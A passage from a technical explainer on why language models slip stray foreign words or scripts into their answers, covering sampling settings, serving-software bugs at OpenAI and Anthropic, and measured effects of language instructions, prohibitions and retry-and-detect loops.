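| Qwen3-30B-Instruct (no trace) | – | 0 of 8 |

Qwen3-30B-Thinking can reason in the wrong language and still answer in the right one, but the three smaller reasoning models often can't. Letting models choose the language of their trace didn't solve this. The distilled DeepSeek model still fell below 90% in six languages, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning in seven. DeepSeek's large model has a similar weakness. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, that it may reason and respond in English when the question is in a language other than English or Chinese.

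Models stayed in English much more reliably. Phi-4-mini-reasoning kept both its traces and answers in English about 100% of the time, even as its accuracy fell from 94% on the easiest problems to 14% on the hardest. But tests like these would usually miss a single Chinese word in an English paragraph.

None of these studies measured whether a stray word in an English trace makes one more likely in the answer. But Li and colleagues counted individual switches in the trace and answer together, which gives an upper limit on switches in the answers of the models they tested. Even QwQ-32B-Preview used Chinese in only three of its 500 English responses, so at most three of its final answers contained any.

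## Sampling settings and server faults

After a model computes its logits, the serving software (the programs that run the model and return its answers) picks a token. The developer's settings control how it picks, and bugs can distort the result.

### Temperature, top-k and top-p

The best-known setting is the temperature $T$. The software divides every logit by it before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

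The software divides the logits by the temperature before sampling. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely. A temperature above 1 gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Because dividing by zero is impossible, at temperature 0 the software uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The software then scales up the remaining probabilities so they total 100%.

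The table applies these settings to the earlier example, "check ___ the array", with the same invented logits of 9.0, 7.5, 6.0 and 5.0.

| Settings | inside | within | through | داخل |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T = 1 | 77.4% | 17.3% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| T = 0.3 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% | 0.0002% |
| T = 2 | 54.6% | 25.8% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| T = 1, top-k = 2 | 81.8% | 18.2% | cut | cut |
| T = 1, top-p = 0.95 | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% | cut |
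| T = 1, top-p = 0.99 | 77.4% | 17.3% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| T = 2, top-p = 0.95 | 54.6% | 25.8% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Greedy | 100% | cut | cut | cut |

At temperature 1, the three English words have a combined probability of 98.6%, so a top-p of 0.95 cuts the Arabic word but 0.99 keeps it. Many services use high thresholds. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a report on faults in its Claude models, gives 0.99 or 0.999 as typical values. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers the English total to 92.6%, so even a top-p of 0.95 keeps the Arabic word.

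None of these settings takes language into account. They cut داخل here only because it is unlikely.

### What lowering the temperature achieves

In 2024, Marchisio and colleagues tested Command R, a Cohere model, at different temperatures. The table shows the share of answers without stray English words, for prompts in six languages with non-Latin scripts. They kept top-p at 0.75.

| Temperature | Average of six languages | Japanese | Chinese |
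| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 97.2% | 96.9% | 95.9% |
| 0.3 | 96.3% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| 0.7 | 94.2% | 91.8% | 90.3% |
| 1.0 | 86.5% | 74.5% | 74.7% |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the share of contaminated answers from 2.8% to 13.5%. (The 13.5% is based on the average pass rate across the six languages, which is 86.5%, although the paper's text gives it as 83.5%.) Most of the increase came above 0.7, so a developer who already uses a low temperature has little to gain from lowering it further. Changing top-p had less effect: at temperature 0.3, the contaminated share stayed between 2.4% and 3.7% for top-p values from 0.1 to 0.75.

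Marchisio and colleagues examined 15 of Command R's answers to Chinese prompts to see why temperature matters. Five contained English. At the nine positions where the model first slipped into English, top-p had left an average of 3.6 candidates for the next token, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. In one case, "called" was the third most likely candidate, with a 22% chance. Many of this model's slips therefore seem to happen when several continuations are about equally good, which is when a lower temperature changes the odds most.

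There is little sign of the same effect in English answers, though the evidence is limited. Command R's English answers passed the line-level check 99.0% of the time at temperature 0 and 99.5% at temperature 1, a difference of one answer in 200. The temperature test did not include a word-level check of English answers, so it could not show whether temperature affects how often single Arabic or Chinese words appear in them.

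Temperature also had little effect on how often Command R answered in the wrong language altogether. When English prompts asked for an answer in another language, every line was in that language in 68.1% of answers at temperature 0 and 64.0% at temperature 1. Even greedy decoding (temperature 0) failed on almost a third of these prompts.

The same paper tested beam search, which extends several partial answers in parallel and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Keeping ten partial answers instead of one raised the share of answers without stray English words from 97.8% to 99.0%. But on prompts that asked for another language, it lowered the share of answers in the requested language from 74.1% to 68.4%.

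Marchisio and colleagues' numbers don't support their conclusion that beam search always beats random sampling on those prompts. The 74.1% comes from a beam of one, which is greedy decoding, and greedy decoding scored 68.1% in the temperature test, so something other than beam search must explain the gap. Beam search also requires more computation, since the model has to extend every partial answer.

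Greedy decoding looked less effective in a 2025 test by Zhang and colleagues, who used it when Qwen3-8B translated from English into other languages. The share of answers with unwanted Chinese or Japanese characters fell only from 4.5% to 4.2%. The test probably included about 2,800 translations, so the difference is about eight answers and could easily be chance.

This is because the wrong-language token was already the most probable one at more than half of this model's confusion points. Greedy decoding prevents a slip where the foreign token ranks second but guarantees one where it ranks first. Suppose a model reaches 100 confusion points. The foreign token ranks first at 57 of them, with a 70% chance of being picked in random sampling, and has a 30% chance at the other 43. Random sampling would produce about 53 foreign tokens, and greedy decoding would produce 57.

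Zhang and colleagues infer that tuning temperature or top-p wouldn't solve the problem either, because greedy decoding is already the least random setting. This seems right for Qwen3-8B, but it can't be a general rule, because Command R's rate of contaminated answers fell by half between temperature 0.7 and 0. How much a lower temperature helps depends on how often the foreign token is the most probable one, which differs between models.

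In the model card for Qwen3-8B, its documentation page, Qwen tells developers not to use greedy decoding when the model reasons before answering, because it can cause worse results and endless repetition. Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for that mode.

### How a presence penalty can bring in foreign words

Models sometimes repeat the same phrase over and over. One remedy is a presence penalty, which lowers the logit of every token that has already appeared in the answer:

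$$z_i' = z_i - \alpha s_i$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the penalty, and $s_i$ is 1 if token $i$ has already appeared and 0 if it hasn't.

The Qwen3-8B card allows penalties from 0 to 2 but warns that a higher value "may occasionally result in language mixing". The August 2026 card for Qwen3.8-27B keeps the warning and recommends a penalty of 1.5 when the model answers directly and 0 when it reasons first. Neither card reports how often mixing occurs or explains why, but the formula suggests a mechanism. A long English answer soon includes the common English words, and the penalty then lowers the logits of all of them. Their foreign equivalents have not appeared, so they keep their full logits.

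Suppose that "inside", "within" and "through" have all appeared earlier in the answer and that the penalty is 1.5. Their logits fall to 7.5, 6.0 and 4.5, while the logit of the Arabic word داخل stays at 5.0. At temperature 1, the probability of داخل rises from 1.4% to 6.1%, making it more likely than "through". With a top-p of 0.95, the sampler now keeps داخل and cuts "through", whereas it would have cut داخل before the penalty.

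Temperature and top-p can hide this effect. For direct answers, Qwen combines the penalty of 1.5 with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8. In the example, "inside" then has a probability of about 86%, so top-p cuts every other word, including the Arabic one. A developer who copies the penalty but raises the temperature or top-p loses that protection. If a model with a presence penalty produces foreign words in long answers, developers can test this explanation by setting the penalty to 0.

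### When the serving software makes mistakes

The settings described so far act on correctly computed logits, but software can also compute the logits incorrectly. *Ekka* (2026), a University of Washington project on diagnosing such faults, uses the term "silent error" for a bug that makes serving software return a well-formed but wrong answer. Unlike a crash, a silent error produces no error message, so the bad text is the only sign of it.

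Quantization deliberately gives up some accuracy to save memory and time by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Marchisio and colleagues compared Cohere's Command R+ at 16 bits and 4 bits, running each version five times. On prompts that expected an answer in the same language, both versions averaged more than 99% on the line and word checks. When the prompt asked for an answer in another language, the pass rate for lines was 91.0% at 16 bits and 90.1% at 4 bits. Quantization alone is therefore unlikely to cause a sudden increase in foreign words, at least when a company does it as carefully as in this test.

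Three incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show what actual faults can do.

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to write nonsense. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT goes off the rails with gibberish answers* (2024) describes unintelligible mixtures of Spanish and English, invented words and phrases repeated over and over. One reply quoted in Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* begins "Would it glad your clickies to grasp-turn-tooth".

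OpenAI had introduced the bug that day with an optimization. Its inference kernels, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), gave wrong results in certain GPU configurations. The company identified the problem within seven minutes of announcing an investigation, and about seven and a half hours later it reported that ChatGPT was working normally. It did not publish the share of answers affected or say which calculation had gone wrong.

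**Claude, August and September 2025.** On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers that run Claude on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, such as สวัสดี, Thai for "hello". The fault also caused obvious syntax errors in code.

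The fault affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September. Claude's users on other companies' platforms did not encounter it. Anthropic describes the users who might have seen such characters as "a small subset" but gives no rate. (The same report says that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected at the worst hour, but this figure is for an unrelated bug that sent requests to the wrong servers.)

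A separate bug in the top-k step overlapped with this one. Anthropic used an approximate version of top-k to sort probabilities quickly across many chips. The compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into TPU instructions, did some of the arithmetic at 16 bits and some at 32. Two operations could then produce different results for which token was most probable, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the candidates. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024.

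On 26 August 2025, Anthropic replaced its sampling code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. The change exposed a deeper fault in the approximate top-k, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It reversed the change for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, and later switched to an exact top-k.

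The misconfiguration raised the probability of wrong tokens. The compiler bug could in principle also have caused some contamination, because it could remove the right token. In the code-comment example, removing "inside" would raise the probability of داخل from 1.4% to 6.3%. But Anthropic attributes the Thai and Chinese characters only to the misconfiguration.

In a report of 31 October 2025, OpenAI described a bug that sometimes made Codex switch languages in the middle of its final answer. The bug was in constrained sampling, a method that restricts which tokens a model can pick so that its output fits a required format. The bug produced sequences of tokens unlike those the model had learned from. OpenAI estimated that the problem affected less than 0.25% of sessions. The company had received complaints about Codex since around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on 15 September, but the report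 doesn't give a start date for the bug.

In OpenAI's example, Codex explains in English where a program uses a certain function, then continues in Korean with advice on what to change if the programmer removes it. The Korean follows sensibly from the English, so a server fault can also produce a foreign passage that fits its context. The software seems to have damaged the text the model was continuing, and the model then continued it sensibly in the wrong language. The random Thai greeting in Claude's answers, by contrast, fits a fault that acted directly on the probabilities.

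### Telling a server fault from a model habit

A model's habits are stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. These stay the same until the company releases another version. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic says it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. If foreign words suddenly become common while the version stays the same, the weights are probably not the cause.

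The Claude incident began suddenly. Anthropic's notice, which Willison quotes, says Opus 4.1's quality was lower from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August. The notice doesn't mention foreign characters, but the dates and affected models match the misconfiguration. A sudden onset doesn't by itself prove a server fault, since a company can change its chatbot's hidden instructions or sampling settings just as suddenly.

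It is stronger evidence of a server fault if the problem depends on the hardware. The same Claude models ran on several kinds of chip and on other companies' platforms, but the foreign characters appeared only on Anthropic's own TPU servers. If the weights had caused them, they would have appeared everywhere. Developers can make the same comparison by sending identical prompts, with identical settings, to one model through two providers. They can also run an open model on their own machine.

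Such a test needs many attempts. If a fault affects 0.25% of sessions, a tester needs about 1,200 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That figure holds only if every session has the same risk, which may not be true. In Anthropic's separate routing bug, follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some people saw repeated problems while others saw none.

The most convincing test for a server fault is a rollback, in which the company restores an earlier version of its software without changing the model. Opus 4.1's quality recovered when Anthropic did this. OpenAI's evidence for Codex is less complete because it published its report before the fix had reached all users. The company had linked the bug to reported language switches but could not yet show that the switches had stopped.

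An intermittent error could come from the model or the server, because random sampling makes a model's habits appear only some of the time, and server faults can be just as erratic. The behavior of Anthropic's compiler bug changed depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The company's usual tests missed the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. After the misconfiguration, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to the tests it runs when it deploys new software.

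These signs don't show what caused the Arabic words in ChatGPT in March 2026. The reports began within a few days of each other, which would fit a server fault, but nobody has published a comparison of hardware or reported a rollback that ended them. The lottery slogans seem more likely to come from the model itself, since OpenAI's support staff expected a future model to fix them. The constrained sampling bug is an unlikely cause because the slogans began in January 2026, after OpenAI had announced the fix for it.

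### Why a prompt can't repair a server fault

A prompt affects an answer only through the logits that the model computes from it, so it can't correct an error introduced after that step. Suppose a Thai token has a logit of −10 in an English sentence, and an instruction to write only English lowers it to −14. The model would almost never write the token in either case. If faulty software then gives the token a probability of 30%, the instruction has made no difference. Lowering the temperature may not help either, because greedy decoding will write the Thai token whenever the fault makes it the most probable token.

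The Codex bug worked differently, because it damaged the text from which the model computed its next logits. A firm instruction might have made the model more likely to return to English, though OpenAI doesn't report testing one. The instruction could not have stopped the software from producing the damaged text.

Users can help the company find the fault by reporting affected conversations. OpenAI changed Codex's feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. Anthropic also relied on users' examples, since its privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations that nobody has reported.

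## Why an instruction to avoid other languages often fails

The easiest remedy is to add a line to the prompt such as "Write only in English" or "Do not use Chinese characters". The model receives this line as ordinary input text, so it can lower the logits of Chinese tokens but can't rule them out.

Suppose a prohibition lowers the logit of one foreign token by $\delta$ and leaves all other logits alone. If the token's probability was $p$, it becomes

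$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{-\delta}}{1-p+p\,e^{-\delta}}$$

If a token has a probability of 2%, lowering its logit by 2 reduces that probability to about 0.28%. The table shows other starting probabilities and, for comparison, a token mask, which sets the probability to zero during decoding.

| Probability before | Logit lowered by 2 | Logit lowered by 4 | Token mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.28% | 0.04% | 0% |
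| 20% | 3.3% | 0.46% | 0% |
| 60% | 16.9% | 2.7% | 0% |

When the starting probability is small, a drop of 2 prevents about six out of seven stray words, but a longer text can cancel out this improvement. Suppose an answer has 50 positions where a foreign token has a 2% chance of appearing. The instruction reduces the chance of at least one stray word from 64% to 13%. In a text eight times as long, the chance is 67% even with the instruction.

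The bottom row matters because some foreign tokens start out as the most likely choice. At more than half of the confusion points in Qwen3-8B's translations, the wrong-language token ranked first. To make such a token rare, an instruction has to lower its logit much further than it would for a token that was already unlikely.

The size of $\delta$ depends on how well training has linked the rule to the tokens it forbids. For rules about language, that link may be weak. Nearly all English answers in the training data contain no Chinese, whether or not the prompt forbids it, so the rule rarely helps the model predict the answer. This is a guess, but it would explain small effects like the one the Qwen team measured.

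### Tests of language instructions

Zhang and colleagues compared their Language Confusion Gate with a warning prompt. The prompt contained an explanation of language confusion, an example of a Korean sentence with the English word "yard" in it, a corrected version, and two instructions to pay attention and avoid the problem. With this prompt, the share of Qwen3-8B's translations containing Chinese or Japanese characters fell from 4.5% to 4.2%.

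At rates this low, that is equivalent to lowering the foreign tokens' logits by about 0.07. Greedy decoding gave the same 4.2%, and here too the difference could easily be due to chance. The true effect could range from a fall of about 1.4 percentage points to a rise of 0.8. Even a fall of 1.4 points would leave more than 3% of the translations contaminated.

However, the prompt described a fault without naming a forbidden language or script. Its example showed English in Korean text, while the 4.5% and 4.2% count Chinese and Japanese characters. "Use only Thai script" might have worked better in the Thai translations. None of the target languages was English, so the result is weak evidence of how well "Write only in English" works. But a translation request has to name the target language, so the original 4.5% occurred even though the model had been told which language to write.

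Marchisio and colleagues found that Command R answered in the requested language more often when the request was separate from the task. When a request such as "Reply in Turkish" stood by itself at the start or end of the prompt, about 85% of answers were in the right language on every line, compared with 69% when the request was part of the task, as in "Write an essay in Korean".

In the same study, adding one worked example to the prompt helped Command R write in the requested language. Across all the requests for another language, the share of its answers that passed the line check rose from 68.1% to 82.9%. But stray English words became no rarer among the answers that passed, where the share without them went from 94.0% to 92.3%.

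Examples helped the base version of Command R far more, raising its pass rate on the line check from 1.1% to 90.7% with one example and to 95.0% with five. This version had not been trained to follow instructions and often translated a prompt instead of answering it, so the examples mainly showed it what the task was. All of these requests asked for a language other than English.

The evidence on English answers is mostly user reports. In *Issue with weird characters appearing*, a Gemini 2.5 user got foreign characters despite asking for English, but doesn't say how often they appeared without the instruction. The user had also turned on structured output, which makes the answer fit a fixed format, usually by restricting which tokens the software can pick. The fault may therefore have come from a step that no prompt can affect, as with the sampling bug in Codex.

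Reports that an instruction worked are just as hard to interpret. If 1% of a model's answers contain a stray foreign word, a user who adds a prohibition has a 61% chance of getting no such words in the next 50 answers, even if the prohibition does nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a prohibition halves this rate, a developer would need about 4,700 answers with it and 4,700 without it.

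### Naming the forbidden thing

People often worry that a prohibition backfires because it mentions what it forbids. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested this for single English words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each of the 2,500 prompts had one obvious answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and the instruction forbade that word.

Rana first measured the word's probability without the ban, $P_0$, and then drew 16 answers with the ban in place. The chance that the model used the forbidden word anyway followed

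$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(-2.95+2.76P_0)}}$$

The model broke the rule in 5% of answers when $P_0$ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was 0.8 or higher. As in the arithmetic above, a ban fails most often when the model strongly favours the forbidden word.

The same sentence also had very different effects on different prompts. Among those with the highest $P_0$, the ban lowered the average probability of the word's first token from 0.93 to 0.22 in the successes, but only from 0.94 to 0.86 in the failures. These falls correspond to drops in the logit of roughly 3.9 and 0.9. (Part of the contrast is built in, because Rana sorted the prompts by whether the model's most likely answer contained the word.)

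The ban made the forbidden word more likely in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes. In another 40% of the failures, it clearly lowered the word's probability, but not by enough. In the remaining third, it changed the probability little.

The pattern was different for words that were unlikely to begin with. Of the 1,004 prompts with $P_0$ below 0.2, 62 failed, and in these the ban raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. In the other 942, it lowered the probability by 0.02. These effects roughly cancel out, so banning an unlikely word achieved almost nothing overall, and sometimes it seems to have put the word into the answer.

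This matters for contamination because a Chinese word in an English sentence is normally unlikely too. But Rana's instruction contained the exact word it banned, while "Do not use Chinese" contains no Chinese tokens. A prompt that lists forbidden characters is closer to Rana's experiment. Rana suggests banning a category, such as all cities, instead of naming "Paris". A ban on a language is already a ban on a category, but Rana did not test this kind of instruction.

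In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in nine open models. Each prompt introduced a topic, included a "do not mention" instruction for a noun, and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The researchers then measured the noun's probability. In most of the models, the noun was more likely shortly after the instruction than at the greatest distance from it, especially when the text in between was about the same topic. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or none of this effect.

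This is weaker evidence that bans backfire, because the main comparison is between a recent ban and a distant one, not between a ban and no ban. Mentioning the noun without banning it might have had the same effect. Several of the models, including GPT-2 Small, had no training in following instructions. The researchers also measured only probabilities, so the results don't show how often a model would write the noun.

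Neither study tested languages or scripts, so the idea that "do not use Chinese" makes Chinese more likely is inferred from results on English words. Anyone with an open model could check it by comparing the total probability of Chinese tokens at the same positions in the same text, with and without the instruction.

### Long conversations and many rules

An instruction may also lose its effect as a conversation goes on. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models eight rules in a file near the start of a conversation. Three required something, such as including an incident number in every response, and five forbade something, such as bullet points. The models then investigated a fault in a web application and finally had to write a detailed report.

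When the report came at turn 5, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time. At turn 16, this fell to 33%, although the model still included the incident number in every response. Gamage had results for individual rules from four of the 12 models tested. Two of the other three showed the same pattern, while the third, Gemma 4 31B, kept to almost all the rules throughout.

It isn't clear that an instruction to avoid foreign words would weaken in the same way. A detailed report makes bullet points more likely, but a long conversation in English should help keep the model in English. If a foreign word does slip in, though, it may make another one more likely.

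*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews further experiments, including SEQUOR, which is more relevant to language contamination because some of its rules, taken from real conversations, are about language. Over 50 turns, accuracy fell by more than 11% for a single rule and by more than 38% when several rules applied at once. Kutomanov gives no separate figure for the language rules, and SEQUOR relied on another model to judge the responses, so a stray word could be missed.

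Another experiment in the review suggests the opposite. Mittal (2026) gave models a second task to do while they followed rules about the form of the answer. Compliance with these rules fell by 2% to 21%, but it hardly fell for prohibitions. Both results could be right, because Gamage made the conversation longer while Mittal made the work harder. Together they don't support a general claim that prohibitions fail more easily than requirements.

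The number of rules in a prompt also matters. Kutomanov describes a test in which the best of 20 models followed only 68% of 500 instructions. In another test, by the time there were 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one. A language rule at the end of a long list could still work in most answers, even if few answers follow every rule. For example, if a model follows each of 80 rules 97% of the time, and the failures are independent, only 9% of its answers will satisfy all of them.

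The clearest evidence about language instructions concerns difficult tasks. In Marchisio and colleagues' benchmark, models failed to respond in the requested language more often when prompts were complex, while prompt length had no clear effect. The benchmark includes only single-turn conversations, so it can't show whether a language instruction weakens as a conversation continues.

Repeating an instruction seems to help when its effect fades. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that models' departures from a user's instructions levelled off over a conversation, and that reminders of the goal reduced them. In one of the experiments Kutomanov reviews, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points on average. Those requirements concerned the form of answers to questions about images, so the gain for a language rule could be quite different.

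### Foreign text in the prompt

Foreign text in the prompt can make a model switch away from English. In a direct test of this, *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* reports that a Hindi sentence made Llama-3.1-8B switch scripts in 58% of its answers, even though the sentence was a note telling the model to ignore it. The software always picked the most probable token, so Hindi tokens must have ranked first where the switches occurred, as in the bottom row of the table of probabilities.

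The effect depended on the language and the model. A Chinese sentence with the same message produced no Chinese characters in this model's answers. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which uses the same tokenizer, switched to Hindi's script in only 1.2% of answers. The tests included no instruction to answer in English, so they don't show whether one would have prevented the switch. All five models date from 2023 or 2024.

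*OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pull in newer models. Its test includes English questions that contain a few Korean words, such as one about why to do a 워밍업 세트 ("warm-up set") before the main exercise. Bilingual speakers agreed that such questions called for English answers, but Gemini 3 Pro answered in English only 22% of the time and GPT-5.1 only 24%. When the inserted words were Chinese, GPT-5.1's rate fell to 8.8%.

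The models seemed to follow simple cues. They answered in Korean more often when more of the question was in Korean letters. They were also more likely to answer in the language of the question's last word, but the first word had no comparable effect.

A worked example in another language can have the same effect as any other foreign text. Marchisio and colleagues also added such an example to prompts that expected an answer in the prompt's own language, and Command R's pass rate on the line check fell from 98.6% to 68.3%. This kind of example can therefore do harm when the user wants an answer in the language of the question, even though it helps when the user asks for another language.

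This is a reason for someone who wants only English to keep foreign text out of the instruction. A prohibition that includes examples of forbidden Chinese characters adds Chinese to the prompt, and so does a retry message that quotes the faulty words. A few characters may have much less influence than a whole Hindi sentence, but they are easy to leave out.

### Choosing the language of the whole answer

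Instructions work much better when the problem is that a model answers in the wrong language. Oh and colleagues repeated their test with an instruction naming the language of the answer. All five models then scored close to 100%, including the two that had answered fewer than a quarter of the English questions in English.

The researchers then replaced this instruction with a general rule. If a question mixed languages within a sentence, the model should answer in the language that provided the sentence's grammar. A second version added four examples. The table shows how often the models correctly answered in English.

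| Model | No rule | Rule | Rule and four examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 57.4% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75.2% | 26.0% | 2.7% |
| EXAONE 4 | 52.3% | 45.7% | 48.5% |

The rule nearly solved the problem for Gemini but made it much worse for Qwen. Telling the models to decide on a language before answering didn't reliably help either, and most did worse on these questions. The models answered in the language they had decided on in more than 92% of responses, but they often chose the wrong one. It is therefore better for a user to name the language than to explain how to work it out.

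These scores don't reflect stray words, because Oh and colleagues identified the language of each sentence, took the majority, and deliberately ignored small amounts of mixing. They separately checked answers that were correctly in Korean and found intrusions from third languages, such as Japanese or Russian. On average, these affected whole sentences in 5.4% of cases and single characters in 2.5%. They did not report whether naming the language made such intrusions rarer.

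An instruction can set the language of an answer and still fail to prevent stray foreign words. A plausible explanation is that preventing them requires the instruction to work at many more points in the text. English text tends to continue in English, so the instruction mainly has to influence the first few tokens to get an English answer. But it has to work at every position where the model might produce a foreign token to prevent every stray word, and one answer may have hundreds of these positions.

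The text already written has a strong effect on the language of a reasoning trace. On the difficult AIME problems, Qi and colleagues got models to reason in the requested language far more often by starting the trace in that language than by instruction alone. On a set of much easier problems, their 32-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model used the requested language 94% of the time with the instruction alone. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also reports that models tended to reason in English despite explicit instructions, and that starting the trace in the target language helped.

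That study found lower compliance when it checked single tokens than when it checked whole sentences. Some of this difference is probably measurement error, since the language of a single token is hard to identify. The difference is still consistent with the other results, in which an instruction affects the main language of the output more than individual words.

### "Write in English" or "do not use Chinese"

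"Write in English" has two advantages over "do not use Chinese": it also excludes languages such as Arabic, Armenian and Thai, and it states what the model should do. It is unknown whether it prevents more stray words in English answers, because the relevant comparisons concern other kinds of rules.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models for answers of an exact length and phrased the same rule in several ways. The table shows how often 11 models gave an answer of the right length, where N is the required number.

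| Wording | Right length |
| --- | --- |
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |

The plain positive wording and the double negative in the last row both did well. In a further test with nine of the models, the positive wording scored 54.9%, the worst "avoid" wording scored 33.8%, and a longer positive sentence with the number at the end scored 36.7%. Keeping the rule short and stating its target early therefore seems to matter more than whether the rule is positive or negative. The best wording also differed between models.

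By analogy, "Write the whole answer in English" should work better than "Avoid using any language other than English". The analogy is loose, because a model can write English easily but has trouble counting words.

*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) gives another reason to state what the model should do. In the study, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 played people with one strong trait, such as frugality, and the trait also affected unrelated answers. An instruction that limited the trait's scope and gave a default for everything else contained this better than a prohibition alone. The paper's explanation is that a prohibition supplies no alternative. "Write in English" does supply one, though for a stray word like داخل ("inside"), the model usually has the English word available anyway.

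The most sensible instruction for English answers is therefore a short request for English, placed on its own line at the start or end of the prompt and repeated in long conversations. It adds little to the prompt and should keep the answer as a whole in English, but no one has measured how much it reduces stray words from other languages.

### OpenAI's ban on goblins

OpenAI has used a prohibition as a temporary fix for another unwanted habit. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to put goblins, gremlins and similar creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company traced the habit to a training reward for a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

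OpenAI removed this reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the hidden prompt that the model receives in Codex. OpenAI doesn't say how well the instruction worked. The article also includes a command that deletes the instruction, for users who want the model to mention goblins again.

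## Detecting foreign text and generating again

Most stray words are intermittent, so a program can check each answer and ask for another one when it finds foreign text. This is a regeneration loop:

1. The program sends the prompt and receives a draft.
2. It checks the draft for unwanted text.
3. If the draft passes, the program returns it to the user.
4. If the draft fails, the program asks the model again.
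5. After $k$ failed drafts, the program stops and falls back on something else, such as another model, an error message or the least bad draft.

Quarkiverse's *Guardrails*, the manual for a toolkit that connects Java programs to language models, describes two versions of step 4. "Retry" sends the same prompt again, while "reprompt" first adds a message to the conversation describing what was wrong with the output. The toolkit allows three retries by default, so $k$ is 4, counting the first attempt.

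No published study seems to have measured how well these retry loops remove foreign words. The evidence on retries comes from work on mathematical proofs, program code and format rules.

### What each check misses and wrongly flags

The simplest check uses Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number and groups characters by script. For English answers, a program can accept Latin letters, digits and punctuation and flag everything else. This is fast and finds even a single character from another script inside a word. For example, a script check would flag "荐告ique", which Jeanchallet, a user on the search company Kagi's feedback forum, got in a French answer from the model GLM-4.7.

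A script check misses Spanish in an English answer, and it wrongly flags π in a formula, a Chinese name in characters and a Russian quotation. Developers can reduce these false alarms with exceptions. The detector in *TLPO* ignores web addresses, function names, units, mathematical symbols, emojis and words that start with a capital letter. Its developers inspected 10,937 flagged cases by hand and found only nine false alarms, mostly rare emojis.

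They also put the chance of a missed error at practically zero, because Unicode assigns each character to a script. That can't be right for text the exceptions cover. For example, an unwanted English word at the start of a Korean sentence would pass if it had a capital letter. The detector was also built for Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese answers, so its low false alarm rate may not hold for English ones.

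A language identification program such as fastText can recognize a Spanish paragraph in an English answer. *TransClean* (2026) uses fastText with a 60% confidence threshold to find translations in the wrong language. But these programs often perform poorly on short texts, according to *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (2026). They also often perform poorly on closely related languages such as Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, according to *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026).

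They are also poor at mixed sentences. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested five programs on sentences that combine two languages, counting each program's top two predictions. For Chinese and English, no program identified both languages in more than 0.38% of sentences. The best result for any pair was 16%, for Basque and Spanish. A single stray word is probably even harder to detect this way.

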